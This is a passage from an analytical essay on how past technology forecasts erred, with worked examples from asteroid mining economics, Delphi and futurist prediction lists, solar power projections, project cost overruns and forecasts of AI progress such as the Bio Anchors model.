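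Telescopes generally can't show how rich an asteroid is, so miners would have to send probes. *How Many Assay Probes to Find One Ore-bearing Asteroid?* (2013) uses Elvis's assumption that half of the metallic asteroids are rich enough. If so, probes to four of them would have a 94% chance of finding at least one good one:

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

All these estimates assume that extraction works. Elvis could not evaluate the probability that it would, so he set it at 100% and called his totals upper limits. He cites an estimate that producing 20 tonnes of platinum-group metals a year from solid rock or metal would take about ten megawatts. The International Space Station's solar panels produce at most 120 kilowatts, according to Fickling, so the mine would need more than 80 times as much power.

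### A machine that processes its own weight in three seconds

In *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (2018), Hein, Matheson and Fries asked how fast a mining machine would have to work to pay for itself. Their 150-kilogram spacecraft mines for 100 days and travels by solar or electric sail, so it needs no propellant. In their cautious scenario, it costs $1 million a kilogram to build and about $5.5 million a kilogram to develop.

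To recover its development cost in five or six years, the platinum miner has to process 0.35 kilograms of rock per second for every kilogram of its own mass. That is its own weight about every three seconds. Over 100 days this comes to

150 kg × 0.35 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 450,000 tonnes

of rock, or nearly a fifth of Elvis's 100-metre asteroid. At ten parts per million, the rock would yield 4.5 tonnes of platinum, which the 150-kilogram spacecraft would then have to carry home. Hein and colleagues concede that such a rate could be difficult to achieve. They also assume a platinum price of $70,000 a kilogram, and at $30,000 this mission would lose money.

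In Hein and colleagues' example, the water miner has a much easier task because water makes up 5% of the rock. It needs to process only 0.23 grams per second for each kilogram of its mass, and each trip would deliver about 15 tonnes. But if it works at half that speed, it never makes a profit, even with the assumption that customers in space will pay $20,000 a kilogram.

### Who would buy it?

Estimates of an asteroid's value are usually made by multiplying its contents by today's price. *How the Space Mining Industry Came Down to Earth* (Zaleski, 2018) mentions a Goldman Sachs report that valued one asteroid's platinum at up to $50 billion. But according to figures in Hein and colleagues' study, the world bought about 255 tonnes of platinum a year at $40,449 a kilogram, for a total of roughly $10 billion.

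Large shipments would lower the price of platinum. Hein and colleagues assume that each extra tonne on the market cuts it by $500 to $600 a kilogram. The table is based on a cut of $500, a yield of 23.6 tonnes of platinum from each of Elvis's asteroids, and unchanged production from mines on Earth.

| Asteroids sold in one year | Price per kilogram | Value at the old price | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
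| 1 | $28,600 | $950 million | $680 million |
| 2 | $16,800 | $1,910 million | $800 million |
| 3 | $5,000 | $2,860 million | $360 million |

Mining the third asteroid would make the company poorer. On these assumptions, no seller could earn more than about $820 million a year, however much platinum it brought back. If mines on Earth cut production by half a kilogram for every kilogram that arrived from space, the limit would double. If they cut it by a full kilogram, the price would not fall and the venture would break even within a year, but Hein and colleagues think such a cut is unlikely. They conclude that platinum mining would be profitable only in a narrow range of market conditions.

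A company could sell its metal slowly, but it would then wait longer for its money. It also couldn't count on a shortage to raise prices. Fickling points out that high prices encourage recycling, substitutes and new mines on Earth. The world now mines about three times as much platinum as it did in the early 1970s, and the price has barely changed after inflation.

Water has a different problem, since it is valuable only to customers already in space. In the year to May 2012, a crew of three on the International Space Station received 3.3 tonnes of water. One of Elvis's small asteroids would hold 236 tonnes, enough for about 70 years at that rate. Spacecraft could also turn water into rocket fuel, but operators have little reason to build spacecraft that refuel in orbit until someone sells fuel there.

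Mining engineers noticed the lack of customers early. *Exploring, Evaluating, and Mining*, a report from a NASA workshop, explains that planning for a mine on Earth starts with the market price of its product. The engineers knew too little about what a large space mine should produce, or how much, so they concentrated on a plan to supply liquid oxygen to low orbit.

### The companies

Planetary Resources, founded in 2012, and its rival Deep Space Industries planned to sell water first. One of Planetary Resources' founders predicted sales of fuel in space by the mid-2020s. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the asteroid-mining bubble burst*, the company had raised $50 million by 2016, and Deep Space Industries raised $3.5 million plus some government contracts.

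They also got the legal permission they wanted in 2015, when Congress gave American companies the rights to whatever they extract in space. But in 2018 Planetary Resources failed to raise the money it was counting on and cut its staff from about 70 to roughly ten. A blockchain company, ConsenSys, bought what was left. Deep Space Industries had already set mining aside to build cheap spacecraft, and an aerospace company bought it.

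Peter Marquez, who had handled policy for Planetary Resources, recalled that pragmatists in the field expected no customers for 12 to 15 years. Venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money within ten years. A former Deep Space Industries executive blamed this mismatch and said the firm had been only $10 million short of the point where its plan would take off. An investor in Planetary Resources replied that neither company had technology that matched its claims.

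AstroForge, a Californian company founded in 2022, wants to mine asteroids for platinum-group metals. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company launched a small satellite in 2023 to test refining in orbit but couldn't get the experiment to run. In February 2025 it lost its second spacecraft, Odin, soon after launch. Aerospace America (2026) attributes the loss to a communications failure, while Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft* says the solar panels failed to deploy.

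AstroForge's next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, is supposed to reach an asteroid and photograph it. In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Matt Gialich, gave it a 70% to 80% chance of success and hoped for mining missions before the end of the decade. The launch was due in 2026, but AstroForge now advertises it for 2027. NASA's *Moon Base* lists the lunar lander that will share its rocket for early 2027. Another company, Karman+, has raised $20 million and booked a February 2027 launch to test sampling. Its founder told Sims that the economics of bringing material back to Earth "seem fuzzy", so the company plans to sell to customers in space.

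### Does cheaper launch change the answer?

Victor Vescovo, one of AstroForge's main investors, thinks it does. He told Sims that the price of reaching orbit had fallen from $10,000 a pound to a few thousand in 15 years and that SpaceX's Starship could bring it down to hundreds. He also said that once a company had returned a few micrograms, scaling up would be "relatively straightforward". Supporters of the shuttle made a similar argument. Shortly before its first flight, Reason's *There's a New Age Dawning* predicted that launch costs of $250 a pound, and eventually $50, would make exploiting space affordable.

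Hein and colleagues' numbers show how much launch matters. In their cautious scenario, a water mission costs about $161 million:

150 kg × ($1,000,000 + $35,000) + $5.7 million ≈ $161 million

Transport costs $35,000 per kilogram, only 3% of the total, so even free launches would barely reduce the total cost. In the optimistic scenario, factories mass-produce the spacecraft for $10,000 per kilogram and transport makes up about three quarters of the cost, so cheaper launches would help a great deal.

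The actual cost per kilogram may be closer to the optimistic figure now than it was in 2018. AstroForge says its DeepSpace-2 spacecraft weighs 200 kilograms and will cost about $10 million, or $50,000 a kilogram. But it carries no mining equipment, and nobody knows how much mining equipment would cost.

For water, cheaper launches also lower the price that miners can charge, because customers could have water launched from Earth instead. Elvis assumed that launching a kilogram cost $10,000 and that miners would charge half as much. If launches cost $4,000 a kilogram, roughly what SpaceX now advertises, and miners still charged half, his 18-metre asteroid would be worth under $500 million instead of $1.2 billion. Cheap launches might attract enough new customers to make up for this. Platinum miners don't face this problem, since they would sell on Earth.

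### More than one missing link

The neutron measurements of 1939 made an atomic bomb much more likely by settling a single question, but no single discovery could do the same for asteroid mining.

Removing any one obstacle to asteroid mining would leave others. With free launches, miners would still need to build a machine that can separate the ore. With perfect extraction, they would have perhaps ten platinum asteroids to choose from, and selling too much would shrink the market's value. With a guaranteed buyer at a fixed price, they would still need a machine that can process its own weight every three seconds. Congress did remove one obstacle, uncertainty over ownership, but the two leading companies gave up on mining within about three years.

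Agar's horizon bias describes the publicity well, since every step sounds possible and none breaks a law of physics. But some of the missing links were known, because engineers and company staff had pointed out the lack of customers. Blocked permission explains very little. Forecasters had no experience from which to estimate a date. Reactor planners could at least have measured how slowly crews poured concrete, but nobody has yet timed the separation of platinum on an asteroid. Gialich hopes for mining missions by 2030 and Lange expects the industry to take another 30 years, and neither has a working mine to extrapolate from.

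## Do technology forecasts err mostly in one direction?

The examples of rockets, reactors and asteroid mines can show how a forecast goes wrong, but not how often this happens or whether forecasts usually err in the same direction. Several researchers have therefore checked whole lists of old predictions for accuracy.

### A hundred innovations for 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale. About 45% counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

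In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the highest-rated predictions were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and a range of uses for lasers. The lowest-rated were human hibernation for hours or months, inexpensive missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Nuclear excavation was physically possible. The United States blew a huge crater in the Nevada desert in 1962 to test the idea, but the fallout helped turn people against it.

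*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. This fits Hall's observation that forecasts held up best for technologies that need little energy, and Hall neither chose nor scored these forecasts. But it doesn't support his explanation over the others, because hibernation also needs little energy.

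Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better result. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. On the milder of two readings Muehlhauser considers, they thought that 90 to 95 of the predictions each had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%, of coming true. Many of the predictions are so radical and specific that it is hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them to happen.

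But the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, each had a chance above 83%. Muehlhauser therefore leans towards the harsher reading, on which the authors expected at least 90 successes and got 45, though they were overconfident even on the milder reading.

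However, a list like this can show errors in only one direction. It contains only developments that Kahn and Wiener expected, so every failure counts as excessive optimism. Like an anthology of failed predictions, it leaves out developments that they didn't foresee. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000. Scoring those would have tested for the opposite error, but there were only ten, compared with a hundred expected developments.

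### The RAND panel of 1964

Three years before the book appeared, the RAND Corporation asked experts to predict dates (Gordon and Helmer, 1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels and answered in four rounds.

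For each development, the experts gave the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening. The table shows the median answer and the range containing the middle half. The dates for the Moon and Mars come from the report's sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000, which draw on the panels' medians.

| Development | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Nearly global by 1969 |
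| Tracking of all aircraft by air traffic control | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Still incomplete |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Hard to date |
| Permanent Moon base | By 1984 | – | Not yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial power station yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
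| People on Mars | By 2000 | – | Not yet |

The one clear success was a project that companies and governments were already building. Most of the other dates were too early by decades, although these eight rows are not a random sample of what the panels predicted. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, published by RAND, Bauman (2020) judges the panels more favorably and credits them with predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. Bauman also points out a large error in the other direction. The experts expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion in 2020.

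The experts knew that distant dates were uncertain. If the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. For an event expected in 2000, that is roughly 1988 to 2024. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels when they would be 90% confident, and those dates were typically 1.8 times as far off as the 50% dates. Fusion's median was 22 years away, so at that ratio the experts would have been 90% sure of it by about 2004:

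1964 + 1.8 × 22 ≈ 2004

When questions were repeated in later rounds, the range containing the middle half of the experts' answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. Sackman (1974) argued in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND also published, that this kind of agreement came from "manipulated group suggestion" and that nobody had checked the method against outcomes. The fusion panel supports part of the criticism, because three quarters of its experts gave fusion at least an even chance of success by 2000.

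Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. "Controlled thermonuclear power" might mean a power station or a laboratory experiment that releases more energy than it absorbs. American scientists achieved the latter in 2022, if one counts only the laser energy reaching the fuel. Clarifying a question could also change the forecasts. One question asked when a machine would comprehend IQ tests and score above 150. After the organisers explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to answer the printed questions, the median forecast moved from 1995 to 1990, and the late end of the middle half of forecasts moved from 2025 to 2000.

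### Three science-fiction writers

Kahn and the RAND experts made forecasts for a living or by invitation. Karnofsky's 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, instead examines predictions by three writers best known for science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they are called the "Big Three" of the genre, before he had seen how their predictions turned out. He commissioned Arb Research, a small research company, to score the predictions in their non-fiction, and Arb searched about a third of it. The table covers only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and had unambiguous outcomes.

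| | All predictions | About technology itself | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. His forecast was more cautious than the RAND panel's, although he was one of its members. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke, another member, predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983. Two American landers had reached Mars by then. Heinlein predicted both that medicine would conquer the common cold and that people would probably still be looking for a cure.

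The percentages depend heavily on how the scorers treated unclear cases. If Asimov's ambiguous predictions about technology counted as failures, his score would fall from 73% to 48%. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

Even verdicts that looked clear were open to dispute. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than 50 years. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb replied that the passage is about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant space travel for the general public. The same reader challenged a prediction Arb had marked correct, that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous.

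Karnofsky thinks these records are respectable because many of the correct predictions were far from obvious. He notes that interesting long-range predictions often come true 40% to 50% of the time, and treats the forecasters' overconfidence as a separate fault. But nobody knows how well a well-informed contemporary would have scored on the same questions. Muehlhauser points out that without a poll of experts from 1967, it is hard to say whether Kahn and Wiener's 45% is good. Arb's difficulty ratings partly substitute for such a comparison, but the raters already knew how things had turned out.

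### Military technology and the standard of success

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army's research laboratory, got a more favourable result, finding the overall accuracy of 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 "quite high". The forecasts came from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and ten senior Army scientists judged them.

Kott and Perconti's standard of success probably explains much of this. They counted a forecast as true if any country had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or put one into even experimental use. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon in quantity. It is close to first demonstration, and Concorde would have counted as a complete success under it. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", by contrast, required routine use.

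They also removed the forecasts' original caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction, which could only make the forecasts harder to satisfy. Accuracy again differed sharply between technologies that gather and process information and those with physical effects, so the average is a poor guide to either group.

### Early or late?

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) compared predicted dates with actual ones for forecasts made at least ten years ahead about technology, energy, economics, population, the environment and natural resources. The researchers extracted 761 forecasts specific enough to check from 16 documents. They could verify 435 and analysed 423. As a whole, the forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late.

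This is the best evidence against a general bias towards optimism, but it is weaker than it sounds. Mullins defines the error as the actual date minus the predicted date, which leaves out events that have never happened. Suppose forecasters predict ten inventions for 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005, and four never arrive. The errors balance among the six that arrived, even though seven of the ten predictions were too optimistic and only three were too pessimistic. Predictions of a Moon base or a fusion power station would be left out for the same reason.

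The sample also mixes inventions with quantities such as population and food production, which may behave differently. It is not independent of the other evidence, because its documents include both *The Year 2000* and the RAND report.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) avoids some of these problems by including predictions that things would stay the same. If forecasters generally expected too much change, these predictions should have been more accurate than predictions of change, but Wise found no significant difference in a set of American forecasts. Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true or were coming true, and experts in the relevant field did no better than other forecasters. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if demand and habits are harder to foresee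 than machines.

### Solar power

Forecasters were much too pessimistic about solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 GW of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency projected about 244 GW for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and by the end of 2024 it had more than seven times as much.

The agency has often replied that its main scenarios show what would happen under particular government policies and aren't forecasts. That excuses some of the error, because governments did adopt new policies. But cost projections were wrong as well. In a 2022 paper, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years these rates give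 very different results:

0.974¹⁰ ≈ 0.77

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

The average projection implied that costs would fall by about a quarter, but they fell by four fifths. None of the 2,905 projections was too optimistic, as some should have been if the modellers' errors had been random. The modellers probably all assumed that the recent fall in costs would soon slow down.

Institutions sped up solar power in ways that a forecaster who considered only obstacles would have missed. Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity when it was still expensive, which gave manufacturers a market, and Chinese companies then built enormous factories.

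Earlier expectations for solar power were too high. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun by 2000, counting indirect sources such as wind, water and wood. All renewable sources together supplied about 6% in 2000. Carter's figure was a goal rather than a forecast, but it shows that people can expect too much from a technology even if the next generation expects too little.

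### Overruns by type of project

The clearest one-sided error is in construction costs, which forecasts tend to underestimate. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected records of more than 16,000 large projects. *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the average cost overrun, after inflation, for 25 types of project, and all 25 averages are above zero.

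| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Nuclear plants overrun their budgets by 120% on average, so a plant budgeted at $10 billion typically costs $22 billion. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia overran by 150%, which is only somewhat worse than average.

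Planners could produce such a record without being optimistic by temperament. Supporters may deliberately understate costs, and governments can also cause overruns by choosing the projects with the lowest estimates. Suppose ten projects would each cost £100 million, and their estimates are spread evenly between £80 million and £120 million, so they are right on average. If the government builds the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about £84 million, and the project will overrun by nearly 20%. Selection on this scale would not explain overruns of 120% by itself.

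Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how far each overran, and adds enough to the new estimate to cover a chosen share of them. British transport guidance from 2004 used this method. Half of past rail projects had overrun by 40% or less, and four fifths by 57% or less. For a planned tramway in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million, that gave

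£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million

£255 million × 1.57 ≈ £400 million

The promoters estimated £320 million, including an allowance for unexpected costs. The tramway opened in 2014, shorter than planned, and cost £776 million. The outside-view forecast was closer than the promoters' estimate, but the actual cost was far outside the range that should have covered 80% of cases. Forecasters can use records of past projects to correct for typical errors and still badly misjudge an extreme case.

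### Many small units or one large one

Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference between nuclear and solar power to repetition. One gigawatt of capacity takes a single large reactor or about 2.5 million 400-watt panels. If a crew finds that its way of mounting panels is slow, it can switch to a better one the next day and use it for all the rest. A reactor crew may take several years to discover a comparable mistake and have no second reactor where it can apply the lesson.

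Repetition also averages out bad luck. If the cost of each unit is uncertain by 30% and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the average cost of 100 units is only 3%:

30% / √100 = 3%

The errors do not cancel out if they share a cause, such as a rise in the price of steel. But a shared error usually shows up in the first few units, when the builder can still revise the budget or stop.

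Manufacturers also learn from repetition. The world's solar capacity doubled more than six times between 2009 and 2024, while its nuclear capacity hasn't doubled since 1985. If each doubling is a chance to cut costs, solar manufacturers had far more chances. Similarly, Falcon 9 flies far more often than the space shuttle did.

Still, repetition can't be the whole explanation. Solar panels have no moving parts and can't melt down, so they would probably be easier to build on budget even if they came in very large units. A low cost overrun also doesn't make everything about a technology predictable. Developers know almost exactly what a solar farm will cost once they have decided to build it, but energy experts badly misjudged how many they would build. Similarly, the shuttle's planners forecast its development cost far better than its cost per flight.

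### Amara's law

Amara's law, a popular saying named after the American forecaster Roy Amara, states that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column from the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, attributes the short-run overestimate to friction. Organisations have to buy a new product, fit it to their existing systems and train their staff, and designers rarely foresee how tedious this will be. The column attributes the long-run underestimate to the many people who later combine the technology with other inventions in ways no one person could have planned.

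The column's main examples are digital music and the internet, which fit the law well. Music files were small enough to send across networks in the 1990s, but record companies and copyright law had not adapted to them. After years of lawsuits and falling sales, streaming changed how nearly everyone listens to music.

Other technologies don't fit Amara's law. The 1975 forecast overestimated the world's nuclear capacity far more for 2000 than for 1980, so the overestimate grew over time instead of turning into an underestimate. The projection for solar power was too low from early on and stayed too low. The law seems to describe technologies that eventually became important, since only those have a large long-run effect to underestimate. It also doesn't specify when the short run ends, so anyone can defend an overoptimistic forecast by saying that the long run hasn't arrived yet.

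### Possibility and timing

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern argues that forecasters are often right that something is possible and that people will want it, but almost always get the timing wrong. His main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the Media Lab, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's researchers correctly foresaw much of ordinary life in the following decades, including pocket computers, but few of them became rich from it. Their successors came along as the last remaining obstacle was being overcome.

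In several of Gwern's cases, a delay looked like a permanent lack of demand. Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York saw a videophone, and when it failed to sell, people said this was because nobody wanted to put on make-up before answering a call. Once smartphones made video calls cheap and clear, people used them routinely. During the dot-com boom, investors in Pets.com were right that Americans would buy pet food online, but the company collapsed. Years later Chewy, a similar business, had sales in the billions.

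The scored forecasts give this claim some support. The Army's scientists found high accuracy, but they asked mainly whether a system existed. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, required the event to fall within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 20-year forecast could be wrong by six years and still pass. Only 14% of forecasts for 11 years or more ahead passed, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter ones. However, Mullins, who worked at the same company as Fye and used a later and broader sample, found no difference in accuracy between longer and shorter forecasts, all of which were for at least ten years ahead.

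Most of Gwern's examples are products that eventually succeeded, and forecasts of those products could be wrong only about the date. Human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener also thought very likely, would not appear in such a collection because it has not become routine. It still might, which makes it hard to refute the claim that forecasts are right about what will happen.

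## How past forecasts of AI progress erred

Several founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades, which was far too early. Since about 2020, AI has more often improved faster than forecasters expected.

### Chess and the core of intelligence

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

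In a separate review of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field on why chess mattered to many early researchers. They believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". According to the same history, somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

Deep Blue won largely by brute search, examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could not read a story or recognise a cup. The early researchers had underestimated how much computing power chess needed and overestimated how much else a machine would have to understand to play it well. The second mistake made progress at chess look like progress towards general intelligence.

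John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988. By 1977 McCarthy thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and guessed the work would take five to 500 years.

The mathematician I. J. Good made several dated forecasts, and his date moved later over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines would start designing ever better machines in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. After eight years of research, the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

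They overlooked how quickly the number of possibilities grows as a problem gets larger. Early programs worked on small, simplified problems. With ten choices at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 versions and a 15-step plan has a million billion. *Fortune* magazine later wrote that researchers in the field had often committed the "first-step fallacy" of treating a working toy program as proof that they were on the way to a useful, intelligent machine.

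### How common was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also described a robot as able to explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but he added that people would keep an advantage in some manual jobs, some problem-solving and face-to-face services.

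The vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one. The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer. The founders' optimism was therefore a minority view by then, although more than half of respondents still expected human-level intelligence by 2022.

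Some people had described the obstacles in print. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult for computers, and that such problems might need a different type of computer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the day at length. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers hardly responded. But he can't be sure he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time.

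After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A collection of 65 published forecasts includes only three from 1971 to 1992. Another boom in the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. The claim that researchers have always thought human-level AI was 20 years away therefore does not hold for about two decades.

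### Driverless cars

In 1995, two Carnegie Mellon University researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that a computer steered 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020.

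Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Brin's forecast was about three years too early for the first public service and missed routine use by much more. By spring 2025 Waymo provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few American cities. Tesla missed both of Musk's targets. It began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

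The remaining 2% was the hard part, because it consisted of rare situations that a car might meet once in thousands of hours. Rare failures are also slow to measure. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*n* / 100 million). To get this chance below 5%, and so be fairly confident that the car is safer than a person, a company would need

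*n* = −ln(0.05) × 100 million ≈ 300 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. (Companies can learn faster from minor crashes and simulations, but these are less direct evidence about deaths.)

Robotaxi companies also needed permission from regulators. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The regulators were responding to an engineering failure, so the regulatory and engineering obstacles are hard to separate in this case.

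### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines outperform people at every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
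| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the first date hardly moved, so researchers seem to have thought that AI was progressing about as expected. Over the next year, the first date moved 13 years closer and the second moved 48 years closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 survey and the next one.

Progress alone doesn't easily explain that jump, since many of the respondents already knew the technology behind ChatGPT. A working product may have made advanced AI easier to imagine, as Carroll's election experiment would suggest. Changes in wording can also shift such answers, but these surveys kept the main questions the same. The surveys can show that researchers changed their minds, but not yet which answer was closest, because none of the predicted dates has arrived.

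### Turning computing power into dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as Bio Anchors. It estimated when AI would bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which would probably require a system about as intelligent as a person. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would take to train an artificial neural network of similar power with the methods of 2020. She then projected when developers would be able to train such a network.

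Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. Nobody knew how many FLOPs it would take to train human-level AI, so Cotra averaged several guesses, known as "anchors". The highest was 10⁴⁵, an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, nearly all of it in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

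Three trends would close the gap: companies would spend more, computing would get cheaper, and researchers would find methods that needed less of it. Together these give the growth in "effective compute". If it grows by a factor *g* each year, the time needed is

years = log(FLOPs needed / FLOPs available) / log(*g*)

Cotra's median came out at about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander, found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing. The worst input was progress in methods. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years the difference is enormous:

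1.3⁵ ≈ 4

3⁵ ≈ 240

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers could improve narrow, well-defined tests faster than general ability, and that a general system might need progress on several separate problems. That obstacle didn't materialise. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. But even Cotra's unadjusted figure would have been far too low, so the choice of study caused more of the error than the adjustment did. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

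A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander describes the gap as a factor of about a trillion.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times | 11 | 2031 |

The middle two rates are Alexander's figures for expected and actual growth. The outer two come from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update of Tom Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's. Alexander's 3.6 may be a mistake, because he gives the same number for the actual growth in computing power alone. Either way, the correction brings the date forward by at least a decade. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

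### Was one input really to blame?

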